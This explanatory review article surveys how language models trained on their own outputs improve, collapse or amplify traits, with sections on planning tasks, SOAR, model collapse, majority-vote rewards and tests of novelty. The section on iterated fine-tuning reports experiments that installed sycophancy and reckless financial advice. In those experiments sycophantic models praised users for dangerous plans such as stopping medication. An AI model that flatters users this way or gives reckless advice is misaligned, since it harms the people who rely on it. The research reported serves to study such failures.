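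The team used three kinds of planning task, with 1,000 tasks of each. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target. In Rovers, it directs robots that collect samples and take pictures on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to marked squares without trapping them in corners. The base model, Qwen3 4B, attempted every task. The team kept the valid attempts and fine-tuned the model on them to make the next generation. If several generations had solved the same task, the team kept the shortest plan because it assumed that users prefer simple solutions.

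| Tasks | Solved by the base model | First generation | Fifth generation | Solved in all three runs, base → fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 154 | 5 → 38 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 206 | 1 → 105 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 97 | 9 → 60 |

(The first three columns of results are averages over three runs.)

Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. When the team trained on every attempt, valid or not, the fifth generation solved only 79 Blocksworld tasks, although it had 4,017 training examples instead of 356. Selection therefore accounts for most of the gain. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the small gain without selection to the model handling the tasks' written format better.

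Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the base model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The team treats this as out-of-distribution generalisation, in which simple plans from early generations become building blocks for harder ones.

The figures are also compatible with sharpening. The base model solved an average of 52 Blocksworld tasks per run, but only 5 in all three runs. Its three runs together must therefore have solved between 76 and 146 different tasks, compared with 154 for a single run of the fifth generation. With more attempts, the base model might also have found many of the longer plans, but the team didn't test this by sampling it repeatedly.

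The model was also tested on the same tasks that supplied its training examples, so it may have solved some of them because it had trained on earlier solutions. It didn't simply memorise the solutions, however, since the 356 examples came from 356 different Blocksworld tasks and the fifth generation solved fewer than half that number. Testing on new tasks would show how much of the gain is general skill.

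### Why this counts as reinforcement learning

Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on valid outputs is a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. For each output y, REINFORCE moves the model's parameters in the direction

R(y) · ∇ log π(y),

where R(y) is the reward, π(y) is the model's probability of writing y, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. If valid outputs get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, the invalid outputs drop out. What remains is the sum of the directions for the valid outputs, and supervised fine-tuning on those outputs follows the same sum. If 52 of 1,000 outputs are valid, REINFORCE divides the sum by 1,000 and fine-tuning divides it by 52. The two updates differ in size but not in direction.

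Outputs from earlier generations need a correction because the current model might be more or less likely to write them. The proof weights each output by the old model's probability of writing it divided by the current model's, so a plan that the old model was three times as likely to write as the current one counts three times as much.

The proof matches a single update more closely than it matches the experiment. For each generation, the team fine-tuned the original base model afresh, went through the data twice, and kept one plan per task. Choosing the shortest plan also adds a preference for short plans that isn't part of a reward of 1 or 0.

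The result still means that repeated deployment has an implicit reward, which users set by choosing what to publish. The team warns that this reward could conflict with a model's safety training, and that any bias in users' choices could accumulate over generations.

### Learning from programs that fail

The loops described so far either discard wrong answers or treat them as correct. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, turn wrong answers into correct training examples with a system called SOAR, which works on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

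For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 Python programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to improve the promising ones, using the errors they produced. A weighted vote among the programs decides the final answer, with more weight given to those that fit more of the examples. The model then trains on the results of this search, and the improved model runs the next round.

SOAR can train on a program that fails to solve a puzzle by changing the puzzle to match the program. If a puzzle requires a mirror image and the program rotates the grid instead, SOAR runs the program and replaces the puzzle's outputs with the program's own. The program correctly solves this new puzzle, in which every grid is rotated, and SOAR trains on the puzzle and program together. The new outputs are correct because the Python interpreter computed them, as in Schröder's experiment with predicted program outputs.

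These relabelled failures helped only slightly. A 14-billion-parameter model writing 3,000 programs per puzzle solved 29.3% of 400 training puzzles before any training and 34.7% after training on correct programs only. Adding relabelled failures raised this to 36.5%, or about seven more puzzles.

After four rounds of SOAR, the share of puzzles solved in a separate test set of 400 had risen by 10 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Two more rounds of training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added another 3 to 5 points. The five models then solved between 36% and 46% each, compared with 14% to 26% for the same search without training. A joint vote among all five models solved 52%.

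Some of these gains probably came from distillation, in which a model learns from a larger model's output, rather than from models learning from themselves. Before the test, Pourcel and colleagues trained each model on programs pooled from all five models and all rounds. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 14.3% of the test puzzles at the start. Training on its own programs from an early round raised that to 19.9%, while training on the pooled programs raised it to 33.0%. The pooled set included programs from later rounds as well as from larger models, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

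The team also argues that SOAR breaks through a ceiling. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, while the trained versions levelled off at higher scores. But these scores depend on the vote, which can reject correct programs. Across the models, the share of puzzles with at least one correct program was 9.5 percentage points higher than the share on which the vote was right. A model's score can therefore stay flat while it keeps finding correct programs, so the plateau doesn't show the limit of what it can solve.

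### What each loop gets from outside

Each of these loops gets something besides the model's own text:

| Loop | Source of problems | What selects or corrects the answers | Other outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Its own games | The rules of Go | None |
| STaR | People | Known answers | Hints that contain the answer |
| Longer sums and mazes | A program, with harder problems each round | Answer length, a vote or a maze checker | Correct answers in the starting range |
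| Problems built from parts | The researchers, with larger problems each round | Filters for invalid joins | A way to divide problems and join answers |
| Planning tasks | A fixed set of mixed difficulty | A plan checker | A preference for short plans |
| SOAR | Fixed puzzles, plus new ones made from failures | A Python interpreter and known answers | Programs from other models |

The planning loop and SOAR kept the same tasks throughout, but these ranged from easy to hard, so each generation could move on to tasks that the last had missed. A loop soon runs out of such tasks when the model can solve most of its problems from the start. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained Gemma-2-2B on its own correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They checked the solutions against known answers and used 2,000 training examples in each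 round, so that later rounds couldn't benefit from more data.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| After one round | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| After two | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| After three | 56.9% | 83.2% |
| After four | 57.6% | 83.2% |

Pass@1 rose in every round, but after the first round pass@20 rose by only one question out of 500. Later rounds therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve within 20 attempts. Even the first-round gain may partly reflect better formatting, because the test required answers in an exact format.

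When Costello and colleagues instead trained the base model on 6,000 human-written solutions, pass@1 reached only 44.0%, but pass@20 reached 85.6%, with 12 more questions solved than after four rounds of self-training. The difference is small, and the human-written set was three times as large as the training set in each self-training round. But it is in the same direction as the difference Yang found between reinforcement learning and training on reference solutions.

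## What repeated training does when nothing outside the model checks it

Most of the training loops that worked relied on an answer key, a plan checker or a Python interpreter. Without such a check, a model learns only from its own text. Repetition might then strengthen the model's existing tendencies, including bad ones such as flattering the user, or it might weaken them with each round.

### Seven traits passed from model to model

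Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave each model one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, and misalignment, which here meant giving reckless financial advice.

To install a trait, the team fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that showed it. This seed model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. That copy wrote the data for the next generation, and so on. The team did not select for better or more extreme answers. GPT-4o-mini scored each generation from 1 to 100 on trait strength and coherence. A run counted as amplification if any generation from the fourth onwards scored at least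 15 points above the seed model.

Traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss trait stayed about constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 generations. With a few dozen answers, the results were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew with a seed set of 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth generation.

The second method used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate web text that later models might train on. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified a trait, and in two of those the trait was misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew with 30 documents per generation but not with 50.

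The team also repeated chat runs in which a trait had grown. When they kept the seed model and changed only the later random choices, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, the trait grew in only 1 of 170 runs. The retrained seed model often didn't acquire the trait, so that last figure makes amplification look more fragile than it is. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could be enough to produce a strong trait instead of a faint one.

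As a trait grew stronger, the model's text usually got worse. The model with the strongest superstition trait wrote almost nothing but emojis, and some models with the hopelessness trait repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural defence against runaway traits, but the models in their sycophancy runs remained fluent while praising users for dangerous plans such as stopping their medication.

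### The exception: preferring the newest model

The third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In this experiment, the preferred answer always came from the latest generation and the rejected one from the original model, as if users always preferred the newest version.

When each generation continued from the previous one's parameters, bliss and superstitious optimism grew reliably, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment grew only slightly. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became very short. The growth mostly disappeared when each generation restarted from the original model.

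Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual training. But continual training isn't sufficient, because they found no amplification when they repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without restarting. Unlike imitation, DPO pushes the model away from the original with every preference pair.

Restarting may not be reliable protection either. If the latest model's answers always win, the reward that best fits the pairs is the logarithm of the ratio of the latest model's probability of writing an answer to the original's. Suppose the latest model shows a trait at twice the original's odds, and the two models are otherwise the same. With this reward and β = 0.2, the reweighting formula from the theory of selection implies that ideal training restarted from the original model would raise the odds to 2^5, or 32, times the original's. Ideal training that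 continues from the latest model would raise them to 64 times the original's.

Ideal training would therefore amplify the trait either way. The real rounds probably stopped far short of the ideal, so restarting limited each generation to the change one short round could produce. The only exception among the restarted runs fits this explanation. With a large dataset and a constant learning rate, the trait grew, but it stopped after the second generation.

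### Which biases grow

These results seem to conflict with *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which argues that bias inevitably grows when models keep learning from their own output. Its analysis uses iterated learning, a theory cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change as each generation learns from the one before.

Every learner in the theory starts with the same prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about how to behave. The learner sees some examples from its predecessor and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then adopts the most probable hypothesis and produces examples for the next learner.

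Suppose each learner sees three answers from the previous learner and adopts the more probable of two hypotheses, "brief" or "wordy". A brief learner writes short answers 60% of the time, and a wordy learner does so 40% of the time. The prior gives "brief" a probability of 65%. Two long answers and one short one aren't enough to overcome this prior, so a learner becomes wordy only if all three are long. This happens 6.4% of the time when the previous learner was brief (0.4³) and 21.6% of the time when it was wordy (0.6³). In the long run, about 92% of learners are brief, although the prior probability of "brief" was only 65%.

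Under idealised assumptions, Ren and colleagues prove the stronger result that the chain eventually settles completely on a hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If a selection step rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

This result depends on learners always choosing the most probable hypothesis and seeing only three answers. If they instead picked a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its updated probability, the long-run share of brief learners would be 65%, with no amplification. With 300 answers, a learner would almost always adopt its teacher's hypothesis, and either habit would typically last for thousands of generations.

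This removes much of the apparent conflict. In the theory, the bias that grows is the prior's, which corresponds to the original model's tendencies. Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues installed were not among those tendencies, and each generation in the imitation experiments started again from the original model. The theory therefore predicts that the traits would fade with few examples and persist with many, which is roughly what happened. It doesn't explain the few small runs in which a trait grew.

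Ren and colleagues tested the theory by asking models to invent acronyms, with the previous generation's acronyms as examples in the prompt. Language models tend to favour common words. In one test, 4 of the first 20 acronyms were common words, and after several generations the share was about 94%. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the share was 25%.

In another test, models had to work out which objects switched on a light, then write new examples for the next generation. Without any check, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 to 6.4 of the eight original examples, depending on the model. When an outside program tested each rule against those examples and the model revised it, the averages rose to between 6.5 and 7.7. Having the model check its own rules was less reliable. Claude 3 Haiku reached the intended rule in 30% of runs without a check,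 15% when it checked its own rules and 50% with the outside program. These percentages are rough because each model was tested on only ten target rules.

### How a judge can move a trait

Selection can change a trait that nobody meant to change. Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own answers, while another model judged which were most helpful. The answers became more helpful but also much longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length and kept most of the helpfulness, but too strong a preference for brevity made the answers less helpful.

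A formula from selective breeding shows how large such side effects should be. Let σ be the standard deviation of a trait among the candidate answers, and let r be the correlation between the trait and the judge's scores. Keeping the answers with the highest scores changes the average of the trait by about

i · r · σ,

where i measures how strict the selection is. If the judge keeps two answers out of six, i is about 0.95.

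For a trait scored from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.3 and r = 0.5, one round of selection raises the average by about 0.14, provided that the trained model reproduces the average of the answers it trained on. If r is zero, the average stays the same apart from chance, and if r is negative, it falls. Once the answers are so similar that σ is 0.05, selection with the same judge raises the average by only about 0.02.

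Whether the trait grows or shrinks therefore depends on how it correlates with the judge's preferences, even if the judge is supposed to reward something else. A model that judges its own answers may strengthen its existing habits, but an outside judge can too, as the growth in length shows. The correlation can also change between rounds because the judge compares different answers each time, so a forecast based on the first round may be wrong.

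Selection over several rounds can take a trait beyond its starting range, as it did with the oil content of maize. Plain imitation applies no selection pressure because nothing judges the outputs.

### Better scores with less variety

Skills can narrow even when the selection is accurate. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, call this "self-improvement reversal". They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. In each round, a model wrote 50 answers per problem. The team then fine-tuned it on the correct ones, trained it with DPO to prefer correct answers to wrong ones, or alternated between the two.

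The paper describes this as improvement without external signals, but it used the datasets' reference answers to determine which answers were correct. Its results therefore show the harm repeated training can do even with a good check. Accuracy with one attempt generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off. Mistral-7B, for example, went from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K when the two methods alternated.

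Wu, Li and Liu then gave the first fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but later versions had solved. It solved nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the later rounds mostly improved how the model chose among answers it could already produce. Du and colleagues found the same for 29 problems after reinforcement learning.

Meanwhile, the answers became more alike in their wording, meaning and equations. This happened to both correct and incorrect answers, so the loss of variety wasn't only due to the models making fewer kinds of mistakes.

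The team also took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from a harder dataset, divided into five difficulty levels. Accuracy fell after repeated fine-tuning and after the alternating method, but rose after repeated DPO. Wu, Li and Liu argue that the DPO gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, because the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. But a wider relative gap can't establish that the model got worse on harder problems, because the gap can also widen when accuracy rises on both levels. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 12% on the hardest, for example, the relative gap grows from 75% to 80%.

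### Model collapse and the value of old data

Training without selection can also destroy variety, through a process that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 as model collapse. When models train repeatedly on generated text, the distribution they learn becomes distorted and rare kinds of output disappear, according to the summary of this finding by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*.

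Sampling error alone can cause this, just as it can make a selection loop lose a rare solution. If 1% of texts concern a rare subject and each generation trains on 100 texts written by the last, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 concerns that subject. A model that exactly copied the frequencies in its data would then never write about the subject, and neither would its successors. The subject's expected share stays at 1%, but in most chains of models the subject eventually disappears.

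Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it limits the damage. If every batch is the same size, the t-th batch makes up 1/t of the data when it arrives, so its random error contributes only 1/t² as much variance as it would alone. The total over all later batches is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which never exceeds about 0.65. The shares therefore drift less over any number of generations than they would in a single generation trained only on new text. Keeping the old data limits sampling error, but it doesn't remove systematic errors in what the model writes.

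Avoiding collapse is also a modest goal, since developers want each generation to be better than the last. Luo and colleagues studied five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new questions, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini) supplied or corrected the answers, and the team added the results to the original human data. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on all the data so far.

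When models wrote questions in the usual way, from a few sample tasks, all five ended 0.5 to 0.9 points below versions trained only on the human data, averaged over four benchmarks. They still did slightly better than the untrained models. In one example, Llama-3-8B became better at several kinds of grade-school problem it already handled well, and worse at some it found hard, including algebra and scheduling. (These skill scores are approximate, since a language model decided which skills each problem needed.)

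The team's own method, KITE, identifies a model's weak skills and has it write questions about them. It then keeps the questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, leaving out those that seem too easy or too hard for it. Models trained with KITE ended 0.7 to 1.0 points above those trained on human data alone. In a longer test with one model, scores rose through nine generations, by less each time. Targeting weak skills seems to have been essential, because Llama-3-8B averaged 45.2% with it and 43.2% without it, slightly below its starting score.

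These gains are small and depend on answers from a stronger model. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method partly distillation. The results show that a model can write useful questions for its own training, but not that it can supply the right answers.

### Rewarding the majority, and rewarding variety

Training without an answer key can reward whichever answer a model gives most often. In Shao and colleagues' test on MATH-500, this worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which studies rewards derived from a model's own outputs, finds that they make a model more likely to give the answers it already favored, and that performance can collapse after early gains.

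In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this with a method called EVOL-RL. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions. Those that reach the majority answer get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others get between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, solutions get more if their reasoning is less like that of the others. A solution with a minority answer therefore never gets more than one with the majority answer, however unusual its reasoning, but the model gains nothing from repeating one solution with the same wording.

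They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 30 AIME24 problems without their answers, then tested it on the 30 problems of AIME25:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority reward only | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

(For EVOL-RL, the paper's abstract gives 16.4% and 37.9% in the same setting.)

The abstract's rise in pass@16 from 18.5% to 37.9% is the difference between two training methods, and much of it comes from avoiding the damage the majority reward does. The gain over the base model is 8 to 12 points, or two to four problems. A larger model with 8 billion parameters gained about 4 points on the same test, but on the AIME24 problems it had trained on, its pass@16 was 1.3 points below the base model's.

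The majority reward nearly eliminated variety. On the AIME24 problems, the smaller model scored 16.7% whether it had one attempt or sixteen, because it solved the same five problems every time.

EVOL-RL includes two other changes that help preserve variety. One rewards the model for choosing tokens less predictably, and the other loosens the clipping limit on how far a token's probability can rise. When Zhou, Liang and colleagues removed the reward for unusual reasoning, pass@16 on AIME25 fell from 42.0% to 37.4%. Removing the bonus for unpredictability lowered it to 27.8%, and removing the looser clipping lowered it to 31.1%. With training on MATH-500 instead, removing the reward for unusual reasoning lowered the score by 7.1 points, about as much as removing the unpredictability bonus. These results support preserving variety more strongly than they support rewarding unusual reasoning as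 the way to do it.

Like any method based on majority vote, EVOL-RL rewards a wrong answer if most solutions agree on it. The tests also stop at 16 attempts, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the additional problems with more attempts.

### Which ingredient changed the outcome

Selection, variety and data from outside the loop had different effects in these studies:

| Study | Result without the ingredient | What changed the result |
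|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | Copied traits mostly persisted or faded | Selection: always preferring the newest model, with training continued from it |
| Ren and colleagues | The preference for common words grew | Selection: passing on only uncommon acronyms |
| Wu, Li and Liu | No comparison that preserved variety | Selection of correct answers raised scores while variety fell |
| Shumailov and colleagues; Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Rare outputs disappeared | Data: keeping the original examples |
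| Luo and colleagues | Ordinary self-written questions did worse than human data alone | Selection and data: questions aimed at weak skills, with answers from a stronger model |
| Zhou, Liang and colleagues | Majority rewards made answers nearly identical | Variety: rewards and training settings that preserve different solutions |

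## How researchers test whether an output is new

A model can give varied answers without any of them being new, so researchers have to compare each answer with some record, such as the published literature, the model's training data or the model's earlier reasoning. The result can depend on which record they use. Mathematicians may already know an answer that is new to the model, and training data that outsiders have never seen may contain an answer that no mathematician has come across.

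### Searching the literature

The simplest test is to search for an existing copy of the answer or a close variant. Finding one shows that the answer is not new to the world, but a failed search shows only that nobody has found one yet.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had found them in published papers. The problems came from a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks Erdős's questions. "Open" on this site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports, and Weil deleted it. Mark Sellke, one of the two mathematicians behind the searches, had described the problems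 more accurately as "listed as open".

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That undersells the search. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes several of the papers it turned up:

- The solution to Problem 515 followed from a more general theorem in a paper that used different vocabulary and never mentioned Erdős or his problem.
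- The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief remark between two other theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.
- For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper on a slightly different question and noticed, without being asked, that its result gave a partial answer.

An ordinary search for the wording of these problems would probably have missed all three solutions, so a failed search is weak evidence of newness. Suppose that half of all AI solutions to "open" problems have already been published, and that a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that a published solution exists is still 17%. A second failed search would lower it to 4% if the two searches were independent, but searches by two language models may well miss the same papers.

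In later cases, searches for earlier solutions had mixed results. On Christmas Day 2025, a student posted an AI solution to Problem 333 as the first of its kind, but within hours another user found that Erdős had published a solution in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). For Problem 728, which AI systems solved in January 2026, a forum member with a strong record of finding earlier solutions found none, though *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) adds that nobody can rule one out. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs, so whether this solution counts as new depends partly on how similar an earlier result must be to disqualify it.

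Results can be hard to classify as new or old. A team led by Google DeepMind ran a model on 700 of the listed problems and reported answers to 13. Quanta Magazine counts four of these as new and nine as old solutions that the model found, whereas *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as new and eight as old.

### New to the world and new to the model

A model can also reproduce a published proof without citing it. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, it gave them a proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro, when asked the question in a fresh session, named Alon's paper.

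The proof already existed, but the literature can't show whether GPT-5 remembered it or worked it out. Its faulty arguments, and the weaker results it reached in other attempts, could mean either that it was reasoning afresh or that it remembered the method imperfectly.

Checking whether an answer was in a model's training data requires searching those data, which outsiders can't do for closed models such as GPT-5. The data could include private solutions, text written by other models, or material that has since disappeared from the web. They might therefore contain an answer that is missing from the literature, or lack one that was published. Outsiders can test for memorised text, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen, but these tests can miss an idea that a model learned without memorising its wording. Open training data solve only part of this problem, because a program can find matching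 words much more easily than the same idea in different words or another language.

### Training on data that are fully known

Researchers can avoid searching the training data by writing all of it themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two main operations. Rotation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

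On pairs of operations that had appeared in training, the models were right every time. The team then tested pairs that it had left out:

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Correct working | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except two shifts | Two shifts | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except two rotations | Two rotations | 100% | 0.01% |
| One of each, in one order | One of each, in the other order | 0% | 100% |

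Shifting the letters of ABCD one place to the left twice gives BCDA and then CDAB. The model wrote BCDA correctly, but then continued as in the most similar training problems, where the next step was to replace each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which would give OPQN.

In the last row, the model's answer was right but its working was wrong. Rotating ABCD and then shifting it gives OPQN, and so does shifting it first, so the model could use the order it had practised and still get the right answer. A test that checked only answers would have counted this as success on a new combination. When the team added an operation for which order mattered, the models got both the working and the answer wrong.

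Zhao and colleagues conclude that this kind of reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They know exactly what each model was trained on, so they can rule out recall as the explanation for a success. The failures are harder to interpret. When the training data contain every pair except two shifts, a rotation always follows a shift. A model could therefore learn to always rotate after a shift and make no mistakes in training, without using the second instruction. This shortcut would have failed with the 25 functions that Yuan and colleagues used, because many different functions could follow each one.

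The length tests have the same weakness. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no strings of three or five letters right, and they added or removed letters to make their working fit the familiar length. They did better when the team grouped the training text in a way that exposed them to a range of lengths. A very small amount of fine-tuning on a missing pair also quickly restored performance. The model had already learned each operation, so the new examples may have done little more than stop it from relying on the shortcut.

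The team also offers a theorem relating error to distance from the training data. In simplified form, it is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error,

where B is the largest possible error on one problem. The distance Δ is the total variation between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. For a pair that never appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem predicts nothing. It also gives every excluded pair the same distance, however closely it resembles the training examples. For some tests the team therefore uses more specific measures, such as the difference in string length.

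### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke argued that the model in an early version of the study, with about 600,000 parameters, was too small to reason at all. He also argued that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model follows fixed steps and never has to abandon one approach for another. People also do badly on unfamiliar problems, but the study doesn't compare the models with them.

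The objection about size is somewhat weaker now that Zhao and colleagues have reported similar results for models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on letter problems. On new pairs of operations, Llama3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%.

But results from fine-tuning a large model on a narrow task may reflect the fine-tuning more than the model's abilities. After training on problems with two steps, both models solved every new problem of that length, but neither solved any with one step. One step is easier than two, so the models had probably learned to always take two. These results don't show how well a large model handles new combinations after training on varied problems.

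### Comparing the structure of the reasoning

Researchers can also compare the steps in a model's reasoning before and after training. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) divides models' written reasoning into short passages and uses a classifier to label each one as one of nine primitives: plan, set up, enumerate, compute, check, hypothesise, backtrack, summarise or other. A sequence of primitives, such as check–compute–check, is called a motif. If a motif appears only after training, the model may have combined familiar steps in a new way.

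The base model was OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a model with 7 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on correct solutions to logic puzzles written by a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner. Reinforcement learning on puzzles followed, using GSPO, a relative of GRPO, either with the ordinary reward or with a bonus for unusual correct solutions. Neither stage included mathematics problems, but the team tested every version on 100 hard olympiad problems:

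| Model | pass@1 | pass@32 | Hypotheses per answer | Backtracks per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5% | 16% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned on puzzles | 2.7% | 23% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% | About 1.2 | About 0.4 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning added no new primitives, but the model combined its existing ones into longer chains. The longest unbroken run of setting up, computing and checking grew from an average of 3.2 passages to 6.6, and the sequence check–compute–check–compute–check became 3.4 times as common. The model also largely stopped hypothesising and backtracking. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that once a model can recognise the right approach to a puzzle, trying alternatives only wastes effort. On hard mathematics, however, the first approach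 often fails, so the model needs alternatives.

The bonus measures the novelty of each correct solution by how improbable its 100 least likely tokens are under the fine-tuned model. An average over all of the roughly 25,000 tokens would hardly differ between solutions, a weakness that also limits the perplexity test. Improbability is still an imperfect measure, because odd wording can be as improbable as a new idea.

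The evidence that the bonus works by preserving these recovery steps is weak. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and the ordinary version must have solved 9 that the bonus version missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 23% of the time. Only 3 of the 24 correct attempts at the 16 problems contained the recovery motifs the team was looking for.

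The transfer from puzzles to mathematics is more convincing, but much of it came from the stronger model's solutions. On another competition, AIME25, fine-tuning raised pass@32 from 34.0% to 73.1%, and reinforcement learning added no more than 3.6 points. DeepSeek Reasoner had very probably been trained on mathematics, so its puzzle solutions may have carried over patterns from that training. The base model also already had considerable mathematical knowledge, and the team attributes the gains to better searching and checking of that knowledge.

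A new motif is not necessarily interesting. The team looked at motifs of up to 15 primitives, each with one of nine labels. There are about 2 × 10^14 possible sequences of 15 labels, so almost any long motif is likely to be new. The labels also leave out what each step contains, so an original construction and a page of routine algebra can both count as "compute".

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that a model's written reasoning may not match what happens inside it. The models that gave the right answer after working in the wrong order are a small example. Motifs can therefore show that training changed how a model sets out its reasoning, but not that an idea is new.

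### Three kinds of creativity

How different an answer must be to count as new depends partly on what "new" means. Margaret Boden, whose classification the OMEGA tests adapted, describes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things within accepted rules, such as a strong Go move that no one has played. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. For example, when mathematicians dropped Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, they got geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees.

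The classification depends on the choice of rules. An unexpected Go move is exploratory under the rules of the game, but it may transform the principles experts play by. For a language model, the rules have to be the methods it uses in practice, because the limits of what it can possibly write exclude almost nothing. Nobody has a complete list of these methods.

Transformational creativity is also the hardest kind to reward. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, observes that mathematics sometimes advances by building a framework in which the original problem disappears. For instance, x² = −1 has no real solution, but mathematicians extended the number system to include one. A verifier that accepts only real solutions would reject that step. Guo expects AI tools to work best where people have fully specified the search and each candidate can be tested. These conditions favour exploration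 within existing rules.

### Old parts and new knowledge

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that selection can produce new knowledge even from existing parts. It draws on Donald Campbell, who coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the evolutionary study of knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Campbell held that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention, in which people or organisms try variants without knowing which will work and keep those that do. The paper argues that RLVR is a real case of this process, and that the resulting knowledge belongs to the system, not to the people who wrote the pretraining text.

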